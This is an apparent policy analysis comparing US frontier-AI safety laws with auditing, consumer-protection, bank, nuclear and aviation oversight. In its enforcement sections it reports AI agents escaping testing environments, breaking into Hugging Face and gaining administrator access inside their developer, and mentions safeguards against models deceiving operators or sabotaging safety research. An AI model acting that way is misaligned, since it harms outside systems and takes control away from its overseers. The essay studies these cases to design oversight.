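Someone worried about weak regulation may welcome this drift, since the agency has a public duty that the brokers lack. But an AI organization that had to wait months for an agency to approve each new testing rule would lose much of its speed advantage over an agency that wrote the rule itself. Constitutional law also limits how much power Congress can give a private body without agency supervision.

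### The shortage of auditors

All three designs depend on people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that build them. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet called today's AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the Assembly committee quotes. They cited a lack of standard procedures, professional rules and resources for complicated audits.

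These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but the shortage is real. It exists partly because few people will train as frontier AI auditors until companies have to hire them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that Illinois's 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to develop after the law's signing. An accounting firm can probably learn to check whether a company followed its written procedures in that time, but learning to tell whether a biological-weapons test was hard enough will take longer.

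Many of the best candidates for auditing jobs work for developers. California makes them wait 12 months before auditing a former employer's work. That is short enough to let them change careers, but it keeps them away from the company they understand best while their knowledge is fresh. A longer wait would make auditors more independent, but their knowledge would be more out of date. Paying them enough to leave is a more direct way to recruit them, and large developers can afford it.

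### Government-assigned audits

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, published the plan that comes closest to the Gujarat design. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover companies that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Federal regulators would set minimum standards for each developer's safety framework, covering weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control.

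Government examiners would do all the examinations at first, because ARI doesn't think a healthy market for verifiers exists yet. Once there were enough qualified verifiers for one of the five kinds of risk, each developer would also choose an accredited verifier for that risk. In the last phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. Officials would still do some of the examinations so that they could recognize bad work.

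The government would always decide whether a framework was adequate, and verifiers could check only whether the developer had followed its framework. In the earlier example, a verifier could report that Birch had kept its vague promise, but a federal official would decide whether "appropriate safeguards" met the national standard.

| Gujarat's change | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | ARI's plan |
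|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company assigns the auditor | No | No | Yes, for one of two verifiers in the last phase |
| Payment through a common fund | No | No | Yes; a regulator runs the fund |
| Independent checks of the auditor's work | No routine checks | Investigation after a complaint | Yes; officials inspect verifiers' work and look into marked disagreements between examiners |
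| Pay that rewards accuracy | No | No | No, but bad-faith work can affect accreditation |

The paired examinations are a clever substitute for back-checks. If Alder's chosen verifier finds no problems and the assigned verifier finds six, officials will know to look more closely. The comparison would fail if both verifiers used the same weak test or both wanted future work from Alder. ARI tries to limit the second problem by rotating verifiers, restricting job moves between verifiers and developers, and capping the share of a verifier's income that can come from any one company.

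That cap would be hard to set in such a small industry. A verifier whose only clients are five developers paying equal fees gets 20 percent of its income from each. A cap of 10 percent would force it to find other work, perhaps testing AI for banks or hospitals. ARI allows for this by adjusting the cap to the size of the market.

The plan would also need many examiners. Examining each of five developers twice in each of five risk areas would take 50 examinations per cycle, although one organization could handle several. ARI expects the volume of work, more than a lack of government skill, to eventually force officials to use private verifiers. The federal testing center's $10 million budget makes that expectation look optimistic, so Congress would have to pay for a much larger staff before the first phase could begin.

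ARI would not give developers immunity from lawsuits for passing an examination. Verifiers might get limited protection from liability while officials were examining the same risks, but would lose it as the public came to depend on their work. This would put the legal risk on verifiers when their mistakes matter most, but it could discourage small organizations from entering a market that already has too few of them.

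## Penalties and lawsuits, compared with consumer protection

If Alder, the imaginary developer with the strict framework, skips a promised test, an auditor can report it and an employee can tell the state, but neither can fine Alder. Under the three state laws, only the attorney general can ask a court to impose a fine, while in Europe the Commission imposes fines itself.

| Law | Who can act | For what | Maximum penalty |
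|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general, in court | Missing or inadequate documents; false or misleading statements; unreported incidents; breaking the company's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general, in court | Essentially the same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general, in court | Similar breaches | Civil penalties on a similar scale |
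| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice | Intentional or negligent breach of the Act's duties; refusing information or access; supplying misleading information; ignoring an order to fix a problem | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California text in AGORA applies the penalty only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk. It doesn't specify how to count violations. If Alder skipped the same test before six releases, the attorney general would presumably claim six violations and Alder would argue for one.

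Members of the public can't sue for these penalties, and SB 53 creates a private right to sue only for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation. But the legislature made the new duties "cumulative" with those under other laws and left existing remedies in place. California's first lawsuit over a frontier developer's loss of control relied on those older laws.

### The first accusation of a broken framework

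SB 53 had been in effect for about five weeks when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

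OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

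When a company writes an unclear rule for itself, a court would have to decide whether to interpret it in the company's favor. In contract law, judges often read an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats advertising similarly. If reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. SB 53 has no such rule. If courts accept any plausible reading that the company prefers, Alder could escape a strict promise by pointing to an ambiguity in it after seeing the test results.

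The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action on the accusation appears to have followed. OpenAI may well have been right about its own framework, but nobody outside the company can tell whether officials rejected the accusation after examining it or never examined it.

### Lawsuits after the Hugging Face hack

Officials reacted much more forcefully when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve eleven categories of documents and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that the tests were under control.

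That last request is awkward, because developers also use such tests to learn whether a model is dangerous. A company that stopped them would have less to disclose and might release the model anyway. The attorneys general had a better case for insisting on a secure testing environment than for ending the tests.

California opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office had been preparing for such work since at least February, when The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that it was "beefing up" its in-house expertise.

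California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, and that it broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

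In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical reports and new safeguards it had produced since July.

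The complaint's title cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as misleading ones, so lawyers can use it to enforce other statutes, and SB 53 may still enter the case that way. But the state doesn't appear to have sought a penalty against anyone under SB 53's penalty clause. That choice makes sense, given that state officials had already said the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

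The older law may also be more expensive for OpenAI. Its maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations of this law and a related one on false advertising. A misleading statement about safety that reached millions of ChatGPT users could in principle cost OpenAI far more than violating a safety framework.

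A few days before Bonta, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same law and cites incidents at several developers. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under it, and they can sue only if they have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court made that requirement easier for organizations to meet in 2023, when it allowed a medical association to count the staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy.

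As of early December 2026, the EU AI Office's investigation of OpenAI over the same hack doesn't appear to have led to a fine. The duties in New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect.

### How broken promises became illegal

The American AI laws copy a method that consumer protection agencies have used for decades, in which a company makes a public statement and the state punishes the company if the statement proves false. Congress has never passed a general privacy law for American businesses, but in the late 1990s companies began posting privacy policies on their websites, and the FTC began treating violations of those policies as deception.

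The FTC's authority comes from a 1938 amendment that bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, whether or not the company intends to mislead them. In 2001 the drug maker Eli Lilly accidentally sent an email that showed all 669 people who had signed up for reminders to take Prozac one another's addresses. Lilly had promised them confidentiality, and the FTC treated the broken promise as deceptive because Lilly hadn't trained and supervised its staff well enough to keep it.

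*The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), by Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, reports that the FTC had brought roughly 170 privacy complaints since 1997, about ten a year. Almost all ended in settlements, so few judges ever ruled on the law. Solove and Hartzog argue that the settlements nevertheless came to work like court precedents, because lawyers studied them to learn what the FTC would tolerate and advised their clients accordingly.

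They also found that the FTC gradually moved beyond enforcing each company's exact words. When a company promised "reasonable" security, the FTC compared its practices with common industry practices, such as encrypting passwords and fixing known flaws. Over time these comparisons produced minimum expectations that applied even to companies with vague policies.

The FTC's standards for data breaches are the most hopeful precedent for dealing with Birch, the imaginary developer that promises only "appropriate safeguards". An attorney general could argue that Birch's safeguards aren't appropriate if they block 90 percent of harmful requests while five competitors block at least 95 percent. After several settlements, that argument might become an informal standard. But the FTC took more than a decade to build its standards, and it had hundreds of breaches to learn from. There are only a handful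 of frontier AI developers, and waiting for hundreds of disasters would do too much harm.

SB 53 is stricter than deception law in one respect, because it penalizes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk even if no customer cared about it. Someone who buys an AI model to write marketing emails probably doesn't choose it for its biological-weapons safeguards, which would make an ordinary deception case harder. SB 53 is more lenient in another respect, because it makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Eli Lilly presumably believed its own privacy policy, so such an exception might have protected it, though a court could have found that belief unreasonable because the company hadn't trained its staff.

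### Twenty-year consent orders

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first act of deception. It usually settles the case through a consent order, a binding agreement that often lasts 20 years. In privacy cases, the company must typically set up a privacy program and hire an outside assessor to examine the program every two years. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek civil penalties for each violation.

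Facebook's history shows both the power of these orders and their main weakness. In 2011, the company settled charges that it had deceived users about who could see their information. It hired the accounting firm PwC as its assessor, and PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. In March 2018, journalists revealed that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through another company's app. Facebook had known about the misuse since 2015.

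An honest assessor can still miss a problem. The FTC's early orders required an assessment of whether the company's program was suitable and working, and assessors could rely heavily on what managers told them. The FTC tightened these terms in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating its earlier order. The new order requires the assessor to gather and test evidence itself instead of relying mainly on management's word. It also lets the FTC approve and remove the assessor, and requires Facebook's chief executive to certify compliance personally.

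California could ask for similar terms if it wins or settles its case against OpenAI. For example, an outside assessor might try to escape from OpenAI's testing environment every six months and report the results to the state. That would give California more information about OpenAI than SB 53 provides about any company, but only after a failure and years of litigation.

The order would also have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required a "reasonable" security program without specifying what the company had to do. A court order that only told OpenAI to test its models safely could face the same objection.

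### Reporting dangerous products

Incident reporting has a precedent in product safety. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. They must report within 24 hours, but a company that isn't sure can normally investigate for up to ten working days first.

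Under consumer protection law, a toaster maker whose engineers find that a heating element could start a kitchen fire must report it, even if there has been no fire and nobody has been hurt. Under the same approach, OpenAI would have had to report a testing environment that agents could escape from, probably before the agents reached Hugging Face. SB 53 is a weaker reporting law because of its injury requirements.

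The product rules are also better at settling when a company knows something. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a company "discovers" what it must report. The lawyers Gray and Noveroske list "discover" among the terms the statute leaves undefined, and advise companies to define it themselves. CPSC rules instead treat a company as knowing what it would have known if it had exercised reasonable care. They also allow five days for a report to reach the chief executive from an employee who understands its importance. A company that fails to look for problems can therefore miss the CPSC deadline, whereas under SB 53 it would only delay the deadline's start.

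A company can report a product to the Consumer Product Safety Commission without admitting that the product is defective, whereas California asks an AI developer to explain why an event qualifies for reporting.

The maximum civil penalty for a related series of product violations has been $17.15 million since 2022. In January 2023 the exercise company Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million, most of it for failing to report promptly that its Tread+ treadmill could pull people underneath. By the time it reported the problem, Peloton had received more than 150 reports of such accidents, including one in which a child died. Unlike SB 53, consumer product law also has criminal penalties. In November 2023 a jury convicted two executives of Gree USA of failing to report dehumidifiers that caught fire, the first such conviction of individuals.

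Even this stronger duty didn't make Peloton or Gree report on time, but regulators could prove the delay because customers had complained, products had burned, and the companies had kept records of both. If an AI agent misbehaves inside a company's network, there may be no customer to complain.

### Eight states sue over ChatGPT

The consumer protection model works best when a product has already hurt identifiable people. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. According to Boone, they claim that the chatbot harms children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model.

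Florida had filed the first state suit against OpenAI in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* explains that the complaint contrasts OpenAI's public messages about safety with documented failures. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the state wants, among other things, findings that the marketing and sale of ChatGPT are a public nuisance and that OpenAI breached its duty of care. The state also wants an order barring the company from collecting children's data without notice.

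These cases have most of what an ordinary deception case needs. OpenAI made public claims about safety, users relied on the product, and some users or their families allege harm. Lawyers can compare the claims with the chat records. OpenAI can answer that a particular user ignored warnings or was already ill, and a court can weigh the evidence. Such cases don't require a special AI law, a computing threshold or a published framework.

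The penalties can also add up. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its deceptive-practices law. If a court counted each of 20,000 misled users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $200 million, although judges often award much less. A developer therefore has a stronger financial reason to be careful about what it tells parents than about what it promises in its safety framework.

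### Harm that nobody has suffered yet

SB 53 covers a different kind of risk. Suppose Birch releases a model that raises the yearly chance of a successful biological attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, Birch has added an expected 100 deaths a year. But in 998 years out of 1,000, no attack succeeds, and nobody can show a court that they were harmed.

If the attack does happen, there will be many plaintiffs, but suing will do little good. The dead can't benefit, and proving that the attackers succeeded because of Birch's model could take years. The damages could also exceed everything the company owns. At $10 million per life, a common figure in American government analyses, 100,000 deaths would be a loss of $1 trillion. A company worth $200 billion can't lose more than that, so the threat of liability covers at most a fifth of the harm.

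Small failures are common with privacy policies and chatbots, and the FTC can learn from them when it enforces deception law. With catastrophic risk, someone has to act on a broken promise before it hurts anyone. SB 53 allows this because a developer that skips a test it promised to run violates the law even if the model turns out to be safe. This may be the strongest argument for the statute, but it holds only if the developer promised something specific.

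California's public nuisance claim offers another way to sue when there is no individual plaintiff. A nuisance suit lets the state act on behalf of the public and ask a court to remove a danger before it causes more injuries. In the state's best-known case, over lead paint in old houses, three paint makers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after nearly two decades of litigation. But Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioid marketing in 2021, partly because it didn't want judges to take over product regulation. OpenAI will probably make a similar argument about AI.

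### When hiding an incident is cheaper

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analyzed when it pays to report one's own violation in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Their model assumes that a violator weighs only costs. Reporting has a certain cost, while concealment carries a penalty only if the state finds out. The violator reports when

cost of reporting < chance of detection × penalty for concealment

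Suppose Alder discovers an incident that it must report, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that California will find out if it stays silent. The penalty for concealment is at most $1 million, so the expected penalty is at most $200,000. Alder will report if doing so costs less than that. If the only cost is $100,000 for the lawyers and engineers who prepare the report, Alder will report. But if reporting would also delay by one day a product that earns $100 million a month, the delay would cost about $3.3 million. That is more than the maximum penalty, so Alder would stay silent even if it were certain to be caught.

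A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the amount of the cap, about every ten and a half minutes. The table applies the formula to this developer under four caps. It treats each cap as the penalty for hiding one incident, although the product-safety cap covers a whole series of violations and doesn't apply to AI models.

| Maximum penalty | Time the developer needs to earn it | Highest reporting cost at which it still reports, with a 20 percent chance of detection |
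|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | 10.5 minutes | $200,000 |
| New York, repeat violation: $3 million | 32 minutes | $600,000 |
| Product safety: $17.15 million | 3 hours | $3.4 million |
| EU: 3 percent of revenue, or $1.5 billion | 11 days | $300 million |

Kaplow and Shavell mainly recommended lower penalties for violators who report themselves. Suppose the incident also reveals that Alder broke its own framework, which is a separate violation. If Alder reports the incident, it risks the full $1 million penalty for breaking the framework. If it conceals the incident, it has a 20 percent chance of paying that $1 million plus another $1 million for concealment. The expected cost of concealment is therefore $400,000, which is $600,000 less than the penalty Alder risks by reporting.

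The state could fix this by promising to cap the penalty for the underlying breach at, say, $390,000 for any company that promptly reports such an incident. Alder would then prefer to report. It would still pay almost as much for the breach as before, so it would have nearly the same reason to follow its framework, and investigators could spend their time on companies that hadn't reported. SB 53 lets the penalty vary with severity, so the attorney general could adopt such a policy without a new law.

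The 20 percent chance of detection in these examples is invented, and the real chance depends heavily on the incident. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim noticed and went to the police, so detection was likely whatever OpenAI did. The California Attorney General also alleges that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI, which an outsider would be very unlikely to see. The expected penalty is $800,000 at an 80 percent chance of detection and $20,000 at 2 percent.

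ARI argues that because SB 53 has no systematic check on compliance, enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and may reach only fairly egregious cases. In the model's terms, the chance of detection is lowest for incidents that only SB 53 could reveal. Raising the cap would help, but a $17 million penalty with a 1 percent chance of detection would deter less than a $1 million penalty with a 20 percent chance.

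### What the calculation leaves out

Companies worry about losing customers as well as about fines. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, warns developers about both the $1 million penalty and lost goodwill among AI users. A hospital that learns its AI supplier hid a security failure may cancel a contract worth far more than the penalty.

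Companies also risk their reputations when they report, and California reduces that risk by keeping reports confidential. If a public admission would cost Alder $5 million in sales but a confidential report would cost it nothing, confidentiality may encourage reporting more than a larger fine would.

A court order could hurt a developer more than either. If a judge barred a company with $50 billion in revenue from testing its most capable models for three months, it could lose ground to competitors, which would hurt it more than a $1 million fine. The lawsuit against OpenAI seeks changes of this kind, though a judge might order something much milder.

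Lawsuits by victims add a further cost, especially if the company knew about a danger and hid it. An internal instruction not to report the problem would be powerful evidence before a jury. Gray and Noveroske advise companies to check whether their directors' and officers' insurance covers the new reporting risks, which suggests that lawyers expect claims against individual executives too.

These pressures probably explain why large developers comply with laws whose fines are very small for them, though they only work if someone discovers a violation. They are strongest for well-known companies that sell to cautious customers, and weaker for a developer that sells little, needs money quickly or expects to be bought.

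### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

The best field evidence on how companies respond to an AI disclosure law comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use it must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of noncompliant use counts as a separate violation.

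Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues studied the law in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, looking for the audit summary and the notice. The students found audit summaries from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent).

The researchers couldn't conclude that the other employers had broken the law. The rules apply only if the software largely determines the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether it does. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might use it only as a minor factor, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so the researchers called the result "null compliance".

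Nearly all the published audits also showed ratios above 0.8, and a common rule of thumb is to suspect discrimination below that level. If a tool selects 30 percent of male applicants and 27 percent of female applicants, the ratio is 0.9. These results could mean the tools were mostly fair, but employers with bad results may also have decided that the law didn't cover them, or stopped using the tool before they had to publish.

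The city could have investigated, but it mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the responsible agency had received only two complaints in about two years. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and 75 percent of the test complaints that auditors phoned in to the city's help line never reached the right agency. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

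If all 17 were real violations, the agency caught about 6 percent of them, even at companies it examined. At that rate, a single $1,500 fine has an expected cost of about $88, much less than a bias audit. Daily fines would greatly raise the expected cost for an employer that used a tool all year, but only if the agency discovered the violation and counted every day.

Frontier developers have less room than New York's employers to deny that the law covers them, because there are few such developers and their computing power and revenue are fairly easy to estimate. But they have just as much room to decide whether an incident meets the legal definition, so a count of zero incidents in California's annual summary would be as ambiguous as those employers' empty web pages. The comptroller's staff had found more violations than the agency by examining the same companies more carefully. California's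 officials currently have no routine way to examine developers like this.

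## Inspectors inside the firm, compared with bank, nuclear and aviation supervision

Supervision is the continuing oversight of a firm by officials who can see its records, question its staff and demand changes before harm occurs, and routine examination is its core. American bank and nuclear regulators have worked this way for decades, and in December 2026 a California legislator proposed something similar for AI developers.

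Supervisors have standing access, so they can read a document or interview an engineer without first suspecting a violation. They talk to the firm in confidence, which makes it easier for managers to admit a problem. They can demand a change because a practice looks dangerous, even if it breaks no rule. And they know the firm, because they spend months or years with the same managers and systems.

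The main thing the state AI laws lack is the power to demand changes before a breach. When Birch, the imaginary developer with the vague framework, released a model that its committee had judged safe enough, the attorney general could do little. A supervisor could have read the committee's notes before the release, asked why the committee trusted a test that left out the hardest steps, and told Birch to run a better one.

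### How a bank examination works

Suppose a bank with $5 billion in assets has lent $1 billion against office buildings. Several weeks before an examination, supervisors ask for the list of loans, board minutes, internal audit reports and the bank's own loss estimates. They pick 80 office loans and read the files. In 12 of them, the building has lost a major tenant, but the bank still values the property as if it were full.

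The examiners discuss the 12 loans with the loan officers, who may know things that aren't in the files, and then with senior managers. If they are still worried, they write a "matter requiring attention", which describes the weakness and sets a deadline for correcting it. The bank's board must respond with a plan. The examiners also rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on six subjects: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, access to cash, and sensitivity to market changes such as rising interest rates. At a later visit, they check whether the bank has revalued the buildings.

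So far nobody has accused the bank of breaking the law. If it does nothing, the supervisors can move to a private agreement, then to a public order, and eventually to limits on its business. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it fixed its management, and kept the limit in place until June 2025. For a large company, a limit that long is a far more serious threat than a $1 million fine.

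Federal law requires a full examination of most banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Regulators assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks.

Bank examination reports and ratings are confidential, and a bank can't publish its own. Federal law also lets a bank give its supervisor a document covered by attorney-client privilege without losing the privilege against anyone else. AI developers have no comparable assurance when they report an incident in California, so their lawyers have more reason to keep the report short.

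Bankers have long complained that examiners use their discretion on trivial matters, such as missing paperwork. In October 2025, two federal bank regulators proposed limiting examiners' demands mainly to practices that could cause material financial harm. That might make examiners concentrate on what matters, but they would also have to predict which small weaknesses will grow.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

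The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two at each operating site. The plant's owner must give them office space and immediate access. The owner must also keep employees from announcing an inspector's arrival to colleagues, so that inspectors see ordinary work.

A resident inspector at a nuclear plant might spend the morning reading overnight logs and listening to the managers' planning meeting, then watch the crew test a backup diesel generator. If the generator starts two seconds late, the inspector can ask for the last ten test results and see whether it has been getting slower. The plant's staff run nearly all the tests, and the inspectors watch a sample.

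The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades its findings from green, for very low safety significance, through white and yellow to red. Worse grades bring more inspections and, in serious cases, an order to shut down. Unlike bank examiners, the NRC publishes most of its inspection reports, leaving out security details. Supervision therefore doesn't always require confidentiality, but banking has a special reason for it, since news of a bank's weakness can start a run by depositors.

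| Question | Reporting duty (California SB 53) | Bank examination | Resident nuclear inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what officials look at? | Developer, within the topics the law lists | Examiners | Inspectors |
| What do officials see? | Summaries and incident reports that the developer writes | Original files, internal audits, board minutes; interviews with staff | The plant itself, its records and its staff at work |
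| When do they see it? | At release, every quarter for internal use, or after an incident | On a regular schedule; continuously at the largest banks | Nearly every working day |
| What can they demand before a breach? | Nothing | Correction of an unsafe practice by a set date | Evidence of safety; the NRC can order changes |
| What does the public learn? | Redacted framework, release summaries, anonymized totals | Little, until a public order or a failure | Most inspection findings |

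### Boeing employees as the government's inspectors

In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety standards for aircraft and must approve each new design, but federal law lets it delegate testing and approval to qualified private people, including the manufacturer's own employees. An authorized engineer at Boeing, for example, is paid by Boeing but decides on the FAA's behalf whether a part meets FAA rules.

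The case for the FAA delegating work to Boeing's engineers is the same as the case for letting AI developers test their own models. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft, and the FAA would need thousands more people to replace them. Flying also became extremely safe while the FAA relied heavily on delegation.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing had changed MCAS so that it could move the aircraft's tail about four times as far as originally designed, and important FAA specialists didn't learn of the change.

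The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that about 45 FAA employees oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees involved in work the FAA had delegated to the company. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the MCAS flight-control software and called the outcome catastrophic. According to the committee, Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not pass the result on to the agency.

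In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described FAA managers siding with Boeing against the FAA's own engineers, so having officials make every decision would not have solved the whole problem.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA delegated more work as the project went on, from 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans initially to 79 of 91 by late 2016. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was more favorable, concluding in January 2020 that delegation was an effective part of a sound system. Both views can be right about different aircraft, because delegation works well for a familiar part with a settled test but badly for a new system whose dangers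 only its designers understand.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it and give them government advisers they can contact directly. It must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of certain critical features. Manufacturers must disclose information about systems that can act without a pilot's command, and may not interfere with the authorized employees.

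An expert panel that the Act created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized this group of employees and reduced opportunities for retaliation. The panel found that Boeing could still retaliate against them through salary and furlough decisions, because it continued to pay them.

The FAA's delegation system, which failed on the 737 MAX, still gave the state more control than SB 53 does. The FAA wrote the standard, chose which decisions to delegate and could take them back. Nobody at an AI developer legally represents the public when a test result is ambiguous. California never required approval, so it has no delegated approval to take back.

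### What inspections and attention achieve

David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied a program in which California's workplace safety agency randomly chose companies in dangerous industries to inspect. Random selection matters because inspectors normally go where accidents have just happened. Injuries would probably fall there even without a visit, since an unusually bad year is often followed by a more ordinary one.

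*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) compared 409 workplaces that government safety inspectors had visited at random between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but were not selected. Inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries afterward, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers estimated that each inspection saved roughly $355,000 in medical costs and lost wages, and they found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

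"Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss" measured injuries through workers' compensation claims instead of employers' own safety logs. This was a good choice because an inspection can make an employer keep better logs, which would make injuries seem to rise. The drop in injuries is strong evidence that a visit from an official can change what a company does. It is weaker as a guide to AI, because a safety inspector can see an unguarded saw blade and knows how to fix it, while AI evaluators still disagree about what a dangerous test result looks like.

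Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser examined continuing supervision in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). Supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them, which makes the effect of supervision hard to isolate. The researchers partly got around this problem by using the Federal Reserve's 12 regional districts. Records of supervisors' hours showed that the largest banks in a district receive more attention than banks of similar size and risk in other districts.

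A bank gets more of its supervisors' time if it is among the largest in its district, which has little to do with how risky it is. For example, a bank with $20 billion in assets that ranks third in its district gets more attention than a bank of the same size that ranks twelfth in a district full of bigger banks. In a comparison of the five largest banks in each district with matched banks elsewhere, those receiving more attention held less risky loans, had more stable results and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less.

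Matching may not remove every difference between the districts, so this evidence is less conclusive than the workplace study. It still counts against the usual objection that close supervision must slow a company down. But banks compete in a fairly stable industry, and a two-month delay would probably hurt an AI developer more than a bank.

### Expense, capture and secrecy

Stationing inspectors at a company is expensive. The NRC charges plants roughly $300 for an hour of an inspector's time, so two inspectors who each work 2,000 hours a year cost about $1.2 million a year. That is 0.24 percent of the revenue of a company just large enough to owe the full duties under SB 53. The company also has to pay its own staff to find documents and explain them.

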